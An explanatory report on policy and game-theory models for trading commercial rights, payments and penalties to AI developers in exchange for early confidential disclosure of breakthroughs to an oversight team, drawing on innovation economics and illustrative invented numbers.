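# Trading commercial rights for early disclosure of breakthroughs

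## What is traded, and why would a developer otherwise keep an advance secret?

In a rights-for-disclosure bargain, the developer of a powerful technology reports an advance early and in confidence to a body that checks new technology for danger. In return, the developer receives or keeps a protected way to profit from the advance. The developer may be a firm, a laboratory, a state or a single person. The idea draws on the economics of innovation, where the patent is the best-known trade of rights for disclosure, and on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

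Suppose an AI laboratory finds a training method that lets it use its existing computers to build a model that rivals would need ten times the computing power to match. The laboratory must then decide whom to tell about the method.

The laboratory knows that the method works, roughly how big the gain is and what a delay would cost, but not whether a rival is a month away from the same result. It may also have only a vague idea of how much the stronger model could help someone attack a power grid. It wants to recover the cost of the research and stay ahead. The oversight team, the body that would receive the report, knows which dangers to test for and perhaps what other laboratories have reported. It does not know that the method exists, and wants to find out while there is still time to act. Rivals do not know about the method yet either, and would pay a good deal just to learn that such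 a method is possible. Most of the people a misused model could hurt take no part in the negotiation.

The method is a breakthrough for the bargain's purposes because it is an advance large enough to change what its holder can do or the risk it poses to others. Disclosure is early if the team learns of the method before the laboratory deploys, sells or publishes anything.

### Information, time and restraint

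The oversight team could try to buy three different things, at very different prices.

Information is the easiest thing to give, because the laboratory can tell the team what it has found and carry on working. Disclosure can be very useful even if nobody slows down. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US clearing house for reports of dangerous AI capabilities, describes a hypothetical case in which a developer discovers before release that its model is good at breaking into computer systems. Government agencies and the developer use the model to find and patch holes in critical infrastructure. A year later a hostile state has a similar model, and its attacks achieve very little.

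The laboratory gives up more when it allows time for checks, because it delays its release while the team runs tests, and each week of delay shortens its lead.

Restraint means that the laboratory gives up a line of research altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states agree to halt dangerous capability research while keeping access to current, safe AI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* combines restraint with payment. Member countries would invest in one joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas), receive equity returns, and ban all frontier training runs outside the project.

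A rights-for-disclosure bargain provides information and usually some time. It does not require the developer to hold back, so the developer could honour every term and then build something more dangerous, provided it reported that too.

### Telling one team and telling everyone

Confidential disclosure and publication affect competition differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that if every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race tightens. In a tight race, the leader loses the option of pausing. If making a finished system controllable takes six more months of work, a leader with a two-month lead who does that work will be overtaken by someone less careful. The laboratory avoids this problem if it tells only the oversight team and the team keeps quiet.

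A developer can also disclose more to some audiences than to others. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sending details of architecture and training runs only to government. Test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. The paper acknowledges that the line is hard to draw, since a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) holds that companies can give government commercially sensitive information at little risk, but this assumes that the government can show good information security.

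The trade can also be criticized for disclosing too little. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes a change of view, from considering openness harmful because it would feed a race to worrying more about what a few insiders could do with a system that nobody else knows about. A confidential report to a small team only partly addresses that worry, because it informs some outsiders but the group that knows about the system remains small.

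### Why silence is the default

Most of the drawbacks of reporting an advance fall on the laboratory itself, and fairly soon. One is that the report might leak. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* says that one of the main reasons companies don't report is fear that poor security elsewhere could expose their trade secrets and damage their reputation. Even a small leak may be enough for others to reproduce an AI advance. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), researchers have replicated breakthroughs from very little information about how they work.

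A report can also bring legal trouble and delay. A company whose model can infer nuclear secrets may have broken the law just by finding that out. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that developers may have strong reasons to suppress what they know unless they have some protection from liability.

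A developer would also keep an advance secret to protect its lead over competitors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expressed a similar fear about the national lead in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A laboratory that delays a release for a safety check also risks losing its lead, though on a smaller scale.

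The benefits of reporting go largely to other people. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, describes this as an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Companies underinvest in preventing harms they will not pay for. The problem is worse for the largest harms because a company can lose no more than it owns. A disaster ten times the size of its assets costs it about the same as one equal to its assets.

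These reasons for secrecy are probably weaker than developers believe, though still strong enough to matter. If ideas leak anyway, a secret is worth less than it looks, which makes a trade more attractive. Askell and her co-authors concede that first movers do not always have an advantage, since later entrants can free-ride on the leader's research. Critics of disclosure in computer security have also argued that it kills the incentive to innovate, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) observes that disclosure spread there anyway, apparently without crippling the industry. That precedent is limited because much of what security researchers disclose is flaws, which are worth less to a competitor than a method for building a better model.

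Competition adds a further difficulty, which Askell and colleagues describe as a collective action problem: everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by defecting. For them, cooperating means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Early reporting fits the same mould. Here are some made-up payoffs to the laboratory:

| | Rival reports | Rival keeps quiet |
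|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory reports** | a = 6 | b = 0 |
| **Laboratory keeps quiet** | c = 8 | d = 2 |

If the laboratory thinks its rival will report with probability p, it should report when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

With these numbers, the left side is 6p and the right side is 6p + 2, so staying silent is better by 2 however much the laboratory trusts its rival. The rival reasons the same way, so both stay silent and get 2 when they could have had 6.

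The paper derives five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each one corresponds to a term in the inequality:

- *High trust*: the laboratory is more confident that its rival will cooperate (a higher p).
- *Shared upside*: mutual cooperation is worth more (a higher a).
- *Low exposure*: cooperating alone costs less (b is less bad).
- *Low advantage*: exploiting a cooperative rival pays less (a lower c).
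- *Shared downside*: mutual defection is worth less (a lower d).

The argument is theoretical, with no data behind it, and the paper acknowledges its simplifications. It assumes that companies care only about profit, which it calls a kind of worst case and does not consider plausible. It also notes that cooperation is easier when the same parties meet repeatedly, because each has a reputation to protect, and harder if AI progress is so fast that the race is effectively a single round.

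### The rights on offer, and who can grant them

A commercial right is a way to change those payoffs. Four kinds are available, and each needs a grantor with a particular power.

| Right | What the developer gets | Who must have the power to grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Rivals may not use or sell the advance for a set period | A state, through its laws and courts; a private contract binds only the rivals that sign it |
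| Permission to deploy | A lawful route to market, or a faster one | A regulator that can legally refuse |
| Revenue share | Part of the income from the advance, whoever sells it | Whoever controls the income: other developers by contract, a public buyer, or the owners of a joint project |
| Protection of lead time | A head start before others learn of the advance or release their own version | The oversight team, for its own silence; a regulator, for holding back rivals' releases |

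An oversight team with no legal powers can offer very little of this by itself. It cannot trade a permission that nobody needs, and in early September 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described US companies as racing ahead with no required oversight from any federal agency or outside body. A regulator that can refuse permission has considerable leverage. *Certified Safe* (2024) draws a comparison with drug companies, which behave well in front of their regulator because their profits depend on it approving a stream of future products. New AI models overtake old ones every year, so an AI developer would need another approval very soon.

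Exclusivity looks the most valuable in theory, but it may be the hardest to deliver for a training method because a rival can use the method unseen inside its own data centre. If rivals agree to leave a market to one firm without state involvement, they face antitrust problems.

Protecting a developer's lead time requires the least from the team granting it, because the developer mostly has that lead already. Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator enjoys a brief monopoly even without a legal barrier. The team adds a promise not to undermine that monopoly.

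Who grants the right also affects how well it works. With the payoffs above, a regulator could offer faster approval, worth 3, to any laboratory that reports, whatever its rival does. Reporting would then be worth 6p + 3 against 6p + 2 for silence, so the laboratory would report even if it expected its rival to stay quiet. If the 3 came instead from a revenue-sharing contract that pays out only if both report, reporting would be worth 9p, which beats silence only when p is above two-thirds. More generally, voluntary arrangements work only to the extent that everyone has an incentive to follow them, as a comment by the *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* author points out.

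Bostrom points out that sharing also gives developers less reason to put speed ahead of safety, because they expect to benefit from AI even if they lose the race. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. A safety shortcut that raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points is then worth 10. If the winner gives 30 to the loser, the gap between winning and losing shrinks from 100 to 40, and the same shortcut is worth only 4. Bostrom suggests that developers hold stock in one another for this reason. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) makes much the same argument about commitments to distribute benefits, but qualifies it with "potentially". Sharing has this effect only if developers believe they would receive their share if they lost, and Bostrom warns that a policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share if the developer can reverse it.

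Exclusive rights reward a laboratory for reporting an advance, but they also make it more important to be first, because the winner gets more and the loser gets nothing. Anyone who designs such a bargain has to accept that side effect or offset it, perhaps by making the holder license the advance to others for a fee.

### Four terms from game theory

Whether the laboratory accepts, and whether it then keeps its word, are separate matters, and economists have standard names for what decides them.

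- The **outside option** is what a developer expects to get if it refuses. If keeping the method secret would earn the laboratory $400 million on average, allowing for the chance that a rival finds it too, its outside option is $400 million.
- The **participation constraint** is the condition that accepting is worth at least as much as the outside option. An offer worth $350 million to this laboratory, after the costs of reporting, fails it.
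- **Incentive compatibility** is the condition that a developer which has accepted does best by disclosing truthfully and on time. Terms that let the laboratory collect its reward and then describe a watered-down version of the method do not meet it.
- A developer's **type** is what it privately knows about its own aims, lead and costs. Two laboratories may look identical from outside when one is two months ahead of the field and the other two years.

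A deal can satisfy the participation constraint and still fail on incentive compatibility, because a generous reward attracts cheats as well as honest reporters. The usual remedy is to adjust the timing of payments. Kolt and colleagues, for example, suggest something like a bond, which developers pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back in instalments for as long as they take part in good faith.

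Type, the private information each laboratory holds, is the difficult one for the oversight team. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models the regulator as designing a set of rules for model providers who know things it does not. It also cites the revelation principle, a classic result under which any outcome that some set of rules can achieve can also be achieved by a simpler set in which each agent just states its type. Theorists can therefore concentrate on rules under which honesty is in each agent's interest, but the team cannot use the principle to work out what any particular laboratory's secret is worth. An offer that persuades a laboratory two months ahead may be far too low for one with a two-year lead, and no offer is high enough for a determined actor whose gain from proceeding in secret exceeds anything the rights could be worth.

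## When does a commercial right outweigh secrecy, and how soon will a developer disclose?

The small model below quantifies a developer's choice between reporting an advance and keeping it secret. The model is original to this report and its numbers are invented, so it can help illustrate which quantities matter but not predict what a real laboratory would do.

### What the developer compares

The model has eight quantities:

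- **V** is the commercial value of the advance if the developer keeps its market.
- **q** is the chance that a rival displaces a developer that stays silent.
- **r** is the same chance once the developer holds the commercial right.
- **l** is the chance that the disclosure leaks and destroys the value.
- **c** is the cost to the developer of the checks and the delay.
- **B** is any payment on top of the right.
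- **m** is the chance that the oversight team catches a developer hiding an advance.
- **F** is the fine for hiding one.

If the developer keeps quiet, it expects (1 − q)V from the market, less mF in fines. If it reports, it keeps the value only if the report does not leak and no rival displaces it, and it also bears the cost of the checks. It accepts if

(1 − l)(1 − r)V + B − c ≥ (1 − q)V − mF.

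This is the participation constraint, with the outside option on the right-hand side. The developer here cares only about its average earnings.

r and l are separate quantities because a disclosure can affect rivals in two ways. In *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, Ponce (2007) models an inventor who publishes what it knows. Publication makes it harder for a rival to patent a competing invention but cheaper to develop it. A confidential report is meant to provide the protection without giving rivals the knowledge, and l is the chance that it fails to do so.

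If an advance is worth $100 million, with q = 0.3, r = 0.1, l = 0.1, c = $15 million and no penalty, secrecy is worth $70 million (0.7 × 100) and disclosure is worth $66 million (0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 15). The developer therefore chooses secrecy, even though the right cuts the risk from rivals by two-thirds. A payment of more than $4 million would change its decision.

The team could close the same gap without paying, either through quicker checks that cost 11 instead of 15 or through better security that cuts the chance of a leak from 10% to about 5.6%. A fine of 50 with a one-in-five chance of detection would reduce the value of secrecy by 10, leaving it at 60. Reporting is worth 66, so the developer would report.

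If the fine is only a term of the bargain, a developer can avoid it by never signing, and secrecy is still worth 70. A fine imposed by law on every developer lowers the value of that outside option. A contractual fine is still useful for incentive compatibility, because it can stop a developer that has signed from hiding its next advance.

This assumes that the right holds rivals back. If they can use the method undetected, r may be no lower than q. With r = 0.3, disclosure is worth only 48 and the payment has to be 22.

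### Why the leader needs the largest payment

A leader, meaning a developer well ahead of its rivals, has a 6% chance of displacement if it stays silent and a 2% chance with the right. The right again removes two-thirds of the risk, but secrecy is worth 94 to the leader and disclosure only 73.2.

The payment each developer needs, if there is no penalty, is

B = c + l(1 − r)V − (q − r)V.

| $ million | First developer | Leader |
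|---|---|---|
| Cost of checks and delay, c | 15 | 15 |
| Expected loss from leaks, l(1 − r)V | 9 | 9.8 |
| Value of protection from rivals, (q − r)V | 20 | 4 |
| **Payment needed, B** | **4** | **20.8** |

The two developers face nearly the same costs, but protection from rivals is worth 20 to one and 4 to the other. Developers who have the least fear of rivals gain the least from this protection, and in a race to build powerful AI, they are often the ones the oversight team most needs to hear from.

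Strengthening the right helps little. Even a perfect right, which would reduce r to zero, would give the leader protection worth only 6. If checks were free and instant, the leader would still be 5.8 short, because it expects to lose more from leaks than it gains from protection.

The problem also grows with the value of the advance. If V rises to $1 billion and everything else stays the same, the first developer no longer needs a payment, while the leader needs one of 73. The result for the first developer may not hold, since a delay probably costs more when the advance is worth more. If c stays at 15% of V, the first developer needs a payment of 40. Anton and Yao (2004), who study inventions with limited legal protection, likewise expect firms to rely more on secrecy as an invention becomes more significant.

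Fines also have a limit. An expected fine of 10 was enough for the first developer but leaves the leader 10.8 short. With a one-in-five chance of detection, a fine would have to be at least 104 to be enough by itself, which is more than the advance is worth.

A licence to deploy is better suited to a leader because it reduces what the leader can earn by keeping an advance secret. Suppose the leader needs a licence for 23% of its income from the advance and can get one only by reporting the advance. Secrecy is then worth about 72.4, just below the 73.2 from disclosure, and the team pays nothing. This requires a regulator that can tell when a product depends on an unreported advance.

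The oversight team usually can't see q, so it may have to make everyone the same offer. If it offers 4, the leader refuses. If it offers 20.8, every other developer gets 16.8 more than it needed. If one developer in five is a leader, the higher offer costs an extra 17.6 per developer on average, so the team should make it only if a leader's early disclosure is worth at least 88. Early warning of a model that could help someone attack a power grid is probably worth that much, but 88 is a lot for a modest improvement in efficiency.

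### How long a developer waits

The analysis so far assumes that the value of an advance is fixed. In practice, a developer can improve an advance before reporting it, at the risk that a rival claims it first.

Suppose the value t months after the breakthrough is

V(t) = 100(1 − e^(−0.1t)).

The value, V(t), rises quickly and then levels off, reaching 26 after three months, 45 after six and 70 after twelve. Only the first developer to claim the advance gets the right. If rivals might claim it at a constant rate of h a month, the chance that none has done so by month t is e^(−ht). The developer therefore chooses the month t that maximizes V(t)e^(−ht).

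Another month of work is worthwhile as long as the value is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the rate at which a rival might take it. The best moment to disclose comes when the two are equal:

V′(t)/V(t) = h, which gives t = 10 ln(1 + 0.1/h).

| Rival's rate per month, h | Month of disclosure | Value by then | Chance of still being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.0 | 91 | 79% |
| 0.05 | 11.0 | 67 | 58% |
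| 0.10 | 6.9 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 4.1 | 33 | 44% |

Doubling the threat from 0.05 to 0.10 brings disclosure forward from about 11 months to about 7. A leader with little to fear is the slowest to disclose, waiting around two years, and is also the most expensive developer to persuade.

The developer waits only because the right covers the advance as it stood on the day of the report. If the right also covered later improvements, and the developer could keep working during the checks, it would report on the first day, because it would have its claim and lose nothing by reporting early.

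### Paying for provisional findings

An oversight team that wants earlier disclosure could pay a fixed reward, R, for a provisional finding at any stage of the work. The developer then maximizes (V(t) + R)e^(−ht). Waiting puts both V(t) and R at risk, but further work can increase only V(t), so the developer has less reason to wait.

With h = 0.05, a reward of 50 brings disclosure forward from 11 months to about 7. A reward of 100 brings it to about 4, and with 200 the developer reports immediately.

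A reward proportional to the value does not make the developer report earlier. If the developer gets an extra 50% of V(t), the gain from another month's work and the loss from being beaten both rise by half, so it still reports at 11 months. But a larger revenue share may persuade a developer to take part.

The fixed reward encourages developers to report too early. At R = 200, the developer reports while V(t) is still zero, when there may be nothing for the team to test. In AI development, a gain seen in small training runs can disappear in large ones, so some of these reports will be honest mistakes.

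Other claims will be speculative. Suppose a report costs 5 to prepare and the reward is 50. A claim is then worth filing if it has more than a 10% chance of passing, even if the developer thinks it is probably worthless. A refundable deposit of 20, forfeited if the claim fails, raises the threshold to about 36%. The deposit will also deter some honest developers that have found something strange and aren't sure what it means, and their reports may be among the most useful.

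A compromise is to pay the developer a small sum when it reports a finding and the rest once the team has confirmed it. The first payment still rewards speed, but the developer can't collect much for a false claim.

### When a larger right delays disclosure

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) show in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* that a more valuable right can lead developers to report later.

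In their basic model, several identical firms pay a running cost to work on the same innovation. Each has a breakthrough at a random moment, which its rivals cannot observe. The value of its innovation then grows, at a slowing rate, until one firm files a patent and ends the race. In equilibrium, where no firm would gain by changing its plan, each firm waits the same length of time after its own breakthrough. It files when

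growth in the value of patenting = interest forgone on that value + running cost + (rate at which rivals would patent × loss from being beaten).

The timing example above is the special case with no interest, no running cost and nothing for the loser.

In this model, a stronger patent gives the firm a larger share of the innovation's social value. This makes both filing now and filing something better later more attractive. The firm waits longer if the gain from further improvement rises by more than the value of finishing and the expected loss from being beaten.

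In the timing example, a larger commercial right can delay or hasten disclosure, depending on which kind of cost dominates. Suppose the developer facing h = 0.05 also spends 1 a month to keep the project going. It reports after 9.2 months rather than 11, because it wants to stop spending. If its share of the value doubles, the same spending matters less and it reports after 10 months. A fixed cost of reporting has the opposite effect. With a cost of 15, the developer waits 12.6 months, or 11.8 if its share doubles.

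Hopenhayn and Squintani then extend the model to a series of innovations, with some firms dropping out after each one. A firm that expects to drop out has little to gain from the next race, so it delays patenting its current innovation and keeps improving it. With enough turnover, stronger patents make firms wait even longer, but if the same firms compete repeatedly and competition is strong, stronger patents make them file earlier. Frontier AI looks closer to the second case, since a handful of laboratories compete year after year. That is some reason to expect a generous commercial right to speed up reports there, although the model concerns public patents, not confidential disclosure.

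They also ask whether firms file too early or too late for society as a whole. Firms tend to file too late because they ignore what the continuing race costs their competitors, but the fear that a rival will file first pushes them to file earlier. Alexander Graham Bell, who knew that others were working on a telephone, hurried to the patent office before he had finished his invention. Timing also depends on the value of keeping the innovation back for more work, which can be higher or lower for the firm than for society.

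Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted the extended model to US seed breeding in the late 1980s, with four competing firms, to estimate the size of the distortion. The expected research time before filing was 7.8 years, compared with a social optimum of 11.1. The resulting innovations had only 62% of the social value of the optimal ones. Cutting the innovator's share of that value from 76% to 34% would reduce the number of firms from four to two and raise welfare by 46%. Most of the gain comes from having fewer competitors, since weakening patents while keeping all four firms would raise welfare by only about 5%.

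These figures are calculated from industry averages and are not a test of the theory. Hopenhayn and Squintani could not observe how the value of a seed variety grows during research, so they chose a growth curve that roughly reproduced the industry's research times and returns. The theory normally assumes that growth slows, but the best-fitting curve has no slowdown. They report that the results hold without that assumption.

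Some looser evidence suggests that firms file too soon. An official at the US patent office estimated that about 3,000 of the 1.5 million patents in force in 2005 were commercially viable. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge other explanations for the low number, such as overconfident inventors and firms that patent only to block competitors.

The paper's measure of welfare counts the value of the innovation but not any danger from it, so an oversight team should not simply adopt its best time to disclose. Keeping a new seed variety secret for another three years endangers nobody, but that is too long for the team not to know about a dangerous AI capability, so it may well prefer a hasty report to a later one.

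Another difference is that a firm in their model earns nothing from its innovation until it files, while an AI laboratory can use a secret training method to build better products before reporting it. If secret use brings in 1 a month, the developer in the timing example waits about 13 months instead of 11. If it brings in 5 a month, the developer never reports, because a rival that strikes at a rate of 5% a month can cost it at most 5 a month on average, given that the advance is never worth more than 100.

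### Faster rivals, steeper rewards and unequal developers

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) also derives the rule in the timing example as a special case. In its model, two researchers each have a breakthrough at a random time, keep it secret, and decide how long to develop the idea. The first to disclose takes everything. Unlike in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, the rate of breakthroughs and the value of further work can both change over time. If both stay constant, each researcher discloses once the percentage growth in her payoff has fallen to her rival's breakthrough rate.

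The main result is that researchers disclose sooner if they are better at having ideas and later if they are better at developing them. When both researchers have breakthroughs more often, each has more to fear from the other, so they disclose less finished work. Adding competitors also makes them disclose sooner. When further work raises the payoff faster, both gain more by waiting.

A reward that rises steeply with quality has this second effect. Bobtcheff and colleagues give the example of academics whose careers depend on publishing in a few top journals. These researchers hold papers back longer because extra polish might get them into one of those journals. In the timing example, a reward that rises with the square of the value delays disclosure from 11 months to 16. A bonus for the most impressive breakthroughs would therefore tend to delay their disclosure.

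Paying the runner-up also delays disclosure, because a developer then loses less by being beaten. If the loser in the timing example receives 20, disclosure comes at about 13 months instead of 11. The oversight team would have to weigh this delay against the safety benefit that Bostrom sees in sharing gains with the losers of a race.

Review speed also affects how soon a developer discloses. If polished papers get through refereeing faster than rough ones, researchers will hold on to papers to polish them, and the more review time this saves, the longer they will wait. An oversight team that clears tidy reports quickly and leaves rough ones in a queue gives developers the same reason to delay.

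When two researchers in the model differ in ability, the one who has breakthroughs more often always develops her ideas for longer, because her slower opponent is less of a threat. If the faster researcher gets faster still, the slower one discloses sooner and the quality of her work falls. An oversight team would then receive early, thin reports from slower developers and late, well-developed ones from the leader.

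Bobtcheff and colleagues find some support for this in a study by Borjas and Doran of mathematics after 1992, when many highly skilled Soviet mathematicians began competing with American ones. Americans in the fields with the most overlap published less, and their papers attracted fewer citations. Limited journal space could explain the drop in publications, but less easily the drop in quality. Neither finding shows directly that the Americans were rushing.

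The same model gives a reason not to judge a disclosure scheme by the number of reports it receives. In the model, researchers who have more breakthroughs also disclose each one sooner, so a rise in patents per dollar of research can overstate the rise in productivity. Likewise, a jump in reports to an oversight team could mean that developers are finding more, or only that they are more afraid of their rivals.

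### The terms a designer can set

Each term of the bargain affects one or more of the quantities in the two examples.

| Term | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the reward | B; a fixed sum on reporting also reduces t | A fixed sum attracts weak claims |
| Duration of the right | r, averaged over the commercial life of the advance | Extra years add little if the advance dates quickly |
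| Scope of the right | r; also t, if it covers later improvements | A broad right can block other developers' work |
| Reporting threshold | The earliest t at which a report counts; also c, through the evidence required | Set too high, it delays reports; set too low, it lets in trivial ones |
| Deadline | The latest permitted t | The developer reports a less valuable advance |
| Penalty | mF; also t, if the risk of a fine grows with each month of silence | It needs legal power and a real chance of detection |

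Extending a commercial right adds less value in AI than in most industries. Suppose an advance earns half as much each year as it did the year before. A two-year right then covers 75% of its lifetime earnings, and a three-year right covers about 88%. For the first developer, whose protection was worth 20 at full coverage, a two-year right is worth 15 and the payment rises from 4 to 9. Extending the right beyond three years would add at most 2.5.

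The reporting threshold is easy to set too high. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that more expensive applications and stricter tests of novelty would make firms wait longer to patent. They consider this delay a benefit where firms are patenting too early, but it is a drawback for an oversight team. If a report counted only once the advance was worth 80, the developer facing h = 0.05 would have to wait 16 months instead of 11. A threshold of 40 would not delay the developer and would still screen out the emptiest claims.

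Commercial value may be the wrong thing to measure. A model can become able to break into computer systems long before anyone has a product to sell, so a threshold based on tests for dangerous capabilities could trigger a report much earlier. The developer would have to run those tests, which adds to c.

A deadline leaves the developer less time for improvements. At h = 0.05, the advance is worth 38.5 on average if the developer discloses at the best moment, allowing for the chance of being beaten. A six-month deadline reduces that to 33.4, and a three-month deadline to 22.3. The team must either make up the difference, about 5 or 16, with a larger payment or back the deadline with a penalty. Most of this loss disappears if the right covers later improvements.

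A penalty can also make the developer disclose sooner, without a fixed deadline. If each month of silence carries a 2% chance of a fine of 50, waiting costs an extra 1 a month on average, and the developer discloses after about 9 months.

In both published models, only the developer knows when its breakthrough happened, so a developer required to report within six months of discovery would be tempted to misstate the date. The deadline must therefore run from an event that an outsider can verify, such as the start of a training run above a certain size or a test score above a certain level. Such a rule would not cover an advance that involved neither.

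A reward that falls on a fixed schedule avoids this problem. Suppose the fixed reward of 50 falls by 2 every month, regardless of when the breakthrough happened. A developer that makes its breakthrough on the first day now reports after about 5 months instead of 7, and the team never has to establish the breakthrough's date. Developers with later breakthroughs get less for the same report, so the team would have to reset the reward periodically. Some developers will wait for the next reset if they know when it is due.

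## How can a developer show an advance without losing it?

An oversight team has to know something about an advance before it can settle the reward, but the developer has good reason to say little until the reward is settled. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) described the same problem for anyone who sells information. Buyers cannot tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost". Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

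The laboratory whose training method gives it a tenfold advantage in computing power can tell the team that the method is very valuable, but a laboratory with no advance could say the same. If the laboratory explains the method, the team won't build a rival product, as a typical buyer might, but it will have its early warning and can start preparing whether or not it ever pays.

Inventors who need investors face this problem too. Dushnitsky and Shaver studied 1,600 start-ups and found that many funding relationships never form, because entrepreneurs may be wary of disclosing an invention that others could imitate (cited in Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, *NDAI Agreements*, 2025).

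Arrow suggests that a buyer who cannot inspect information before paying may go by the average value of similar information in the past. A team that did so would lose the best reports. Suppose three kinds of advance are equally common. Keeping them secret is worth $10 million, $40 million and $100 million to their developers, and an early report is worth 20% more to the team, or $12 million, $48 million and $120 million. The average report is worth $60 million, which is the most the team can sensibly offer without looking, so the developer whose secret is worth $100 million refuses. The other two reports are worth $30 million on average, so the developer whose secret is worth $40 million refuses too. The team ends up paying at most $12 million for the least valuable advance, even though all three trades could have left both sides better off.

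Arrow also notes that the paradox would disappear if the seller kept property rights in the use of the information. This is an advantage of rewarding the laboratory with a commercial right rather than cash. If the laboratory gets two years' exclusive use of its method, the market determines the value of that right. The team still has to judge whether the advance qualifies and how broad the right should be. Arrow doubted, however, that any law could give anyone full ownership of information, since using it reveals part of it and employees carry it from firm to firm.

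### Getting paid for not telling a rival

Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, asked how an inventor with little money and no legal protection could earn anything from an invention that is easy to copy. Such an inventor can negotiate a contract before revealing the invention, or reveal it and negotiate afterwards. They found that an inventor who reveals first can expect a sizable share of the market value. Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, explain how this works:

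1. The inventor knows whether the invention is valuable or worthless, but cannot prove it without giving it away. Two competing firms could use it.
2. The inventor explains it to one of them. That firm now knows what the invention is worth and could use it without paying.
3. The inventor can still tell the other firm, which would turn a monopoly into a duopoly.
4. The informed firm therefore offers a payment, tied to its profits, that makes silence the better choice for the inventor.

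Suppose a monopoly on the invention is worth 100, and each firm earns 30 if both have it. The uninformed firm would gain up to 30 from learning about the invention and can offer the inventor part of that, so the inventor would profit from carrying out the threat to tell it. The informed firm has to pay roughly 30 for the inventor's silence and keeps about 70. If competition would eliminate both firms' profits, the uninformed firm has nothing to offer and the threat isn't credible.

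Anton and Yao call this their blackmail model, and with a dangerous advance it would resemble actual blackmail. A laboratory could report its method to the oversight team and hint that a careless rival would also pay for it. The team would then pay according to the damage the rival might do, so the most dangerous advances would earn the most. The threat also works only while the laboratory is free to spread the method, which the team is trying to prevent.

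A leading laboratory probably wouldn't carry out such a threat, because doing so would give away its own lead. An engineer who has left with the secret and has no product to protect might carry it out. A law against passing on dangerous methods removes the hazard but also the inventor's bargaining power, so the inventor needs some other assurance of payment.

### Revealing part and betting on the rest

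In *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), an inventor first reveals only part of an idea, which is a stock of know-how that raises a firm's chance of developing a successful product. Two competing firms can freely use that part, and they then bid for the rest. Each bid promises the inventor a payment if the winning bidder is the only firm to succeed. Otherwise, the inventor pays the winning bidder. This payment works as a bond, and it cannot exceed what the inventor can afford to lose.

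Let α be each firm's chance of success without the inventor, θ the chance with the whole idea, Π the value of being the only firm to succeed, and L the bond. As long as L is less than αΠ, the inventor reveals enough to raise both firms' chances to

r = L/Π + (1 − L/(αΠ))θ

and earns (θ − r)Π.

With Π = 100, α = 0.2 and θ = 0.6, a bond of 20 is the limiting case, where the inventor gives away nothing useful and captures the idea's full value.

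| Bond, L | Each firm's chance after the free disclosure | Inventor's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 (the whole idea) | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.2 (nothing useful) | 40 |

The bond stops inventors from bluffing. With a bond of 5, the winning contract pays the inventor 45 if the firm is the only one to succeed and costs the inventor 5 otherwise. The chance of sole success is 30%, so the inventor expects to earn 10. An inventor whose whole idea is worth only 0.5 could reveal all of it and pretend to have more. The chance of sole success would then be 25%, and the contract would be worth 7.5. That inventor could have earned the same 7.5 by revealing less and being honest, so bluffing gains nothing.

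Inventors who have spent all their money on research do worst, because they have to reveal the most to be believed. Anton and Yao suggest that these inventors might find a financial backer, such as a venture capitalist, before approaching a buyer.

Telling part of a dangerous idea to two competing firms is a bad start. An oversight team is a single listener, a case Anton and Yao also consider. An inventor who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a single buyer earns the same 10, however much it reveals beforehand, because the bond alone secures those earnings.

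If the buyer has the stronger bargaining position, the inventor can still earn 10, but only because it could go public and start a bidding contest. An oversight team normally writes the terms, so a developer would have to rely on this threat, which is also dangerous. In a safer arrangement, the team would commit to its terms in advance, the developer would post a bond, and the payment would depend on later results. Anton and Yao use commercial success as the result, but it may take years to observe and doesn't measure danger. The developer may also have held back the dangerous part.

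### What the practical devices can prove

The cheapest option is a sealed, dated deposit. The laboratory writes down its method, adds a long random number and runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The laboratory gives the team only the fingerprint. Nobody can recover the method from it, and the laboratory can't swap in another file later because the fingerprints wouldn't match. When the laboratory reveals the file, the team can confirm that the description existed on the day of the deposit.

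A sealed deposit can help settle which of two laboratories was first. It doesn't show that the method works or that the laboratory hadn't withheld it for a year, so it is little use for enforcing a reporting deadline. A laboratory could also deposit fifty guesses and open only the one that proved right, unless the team charges for each deposit or requires the laboratory to open them all.

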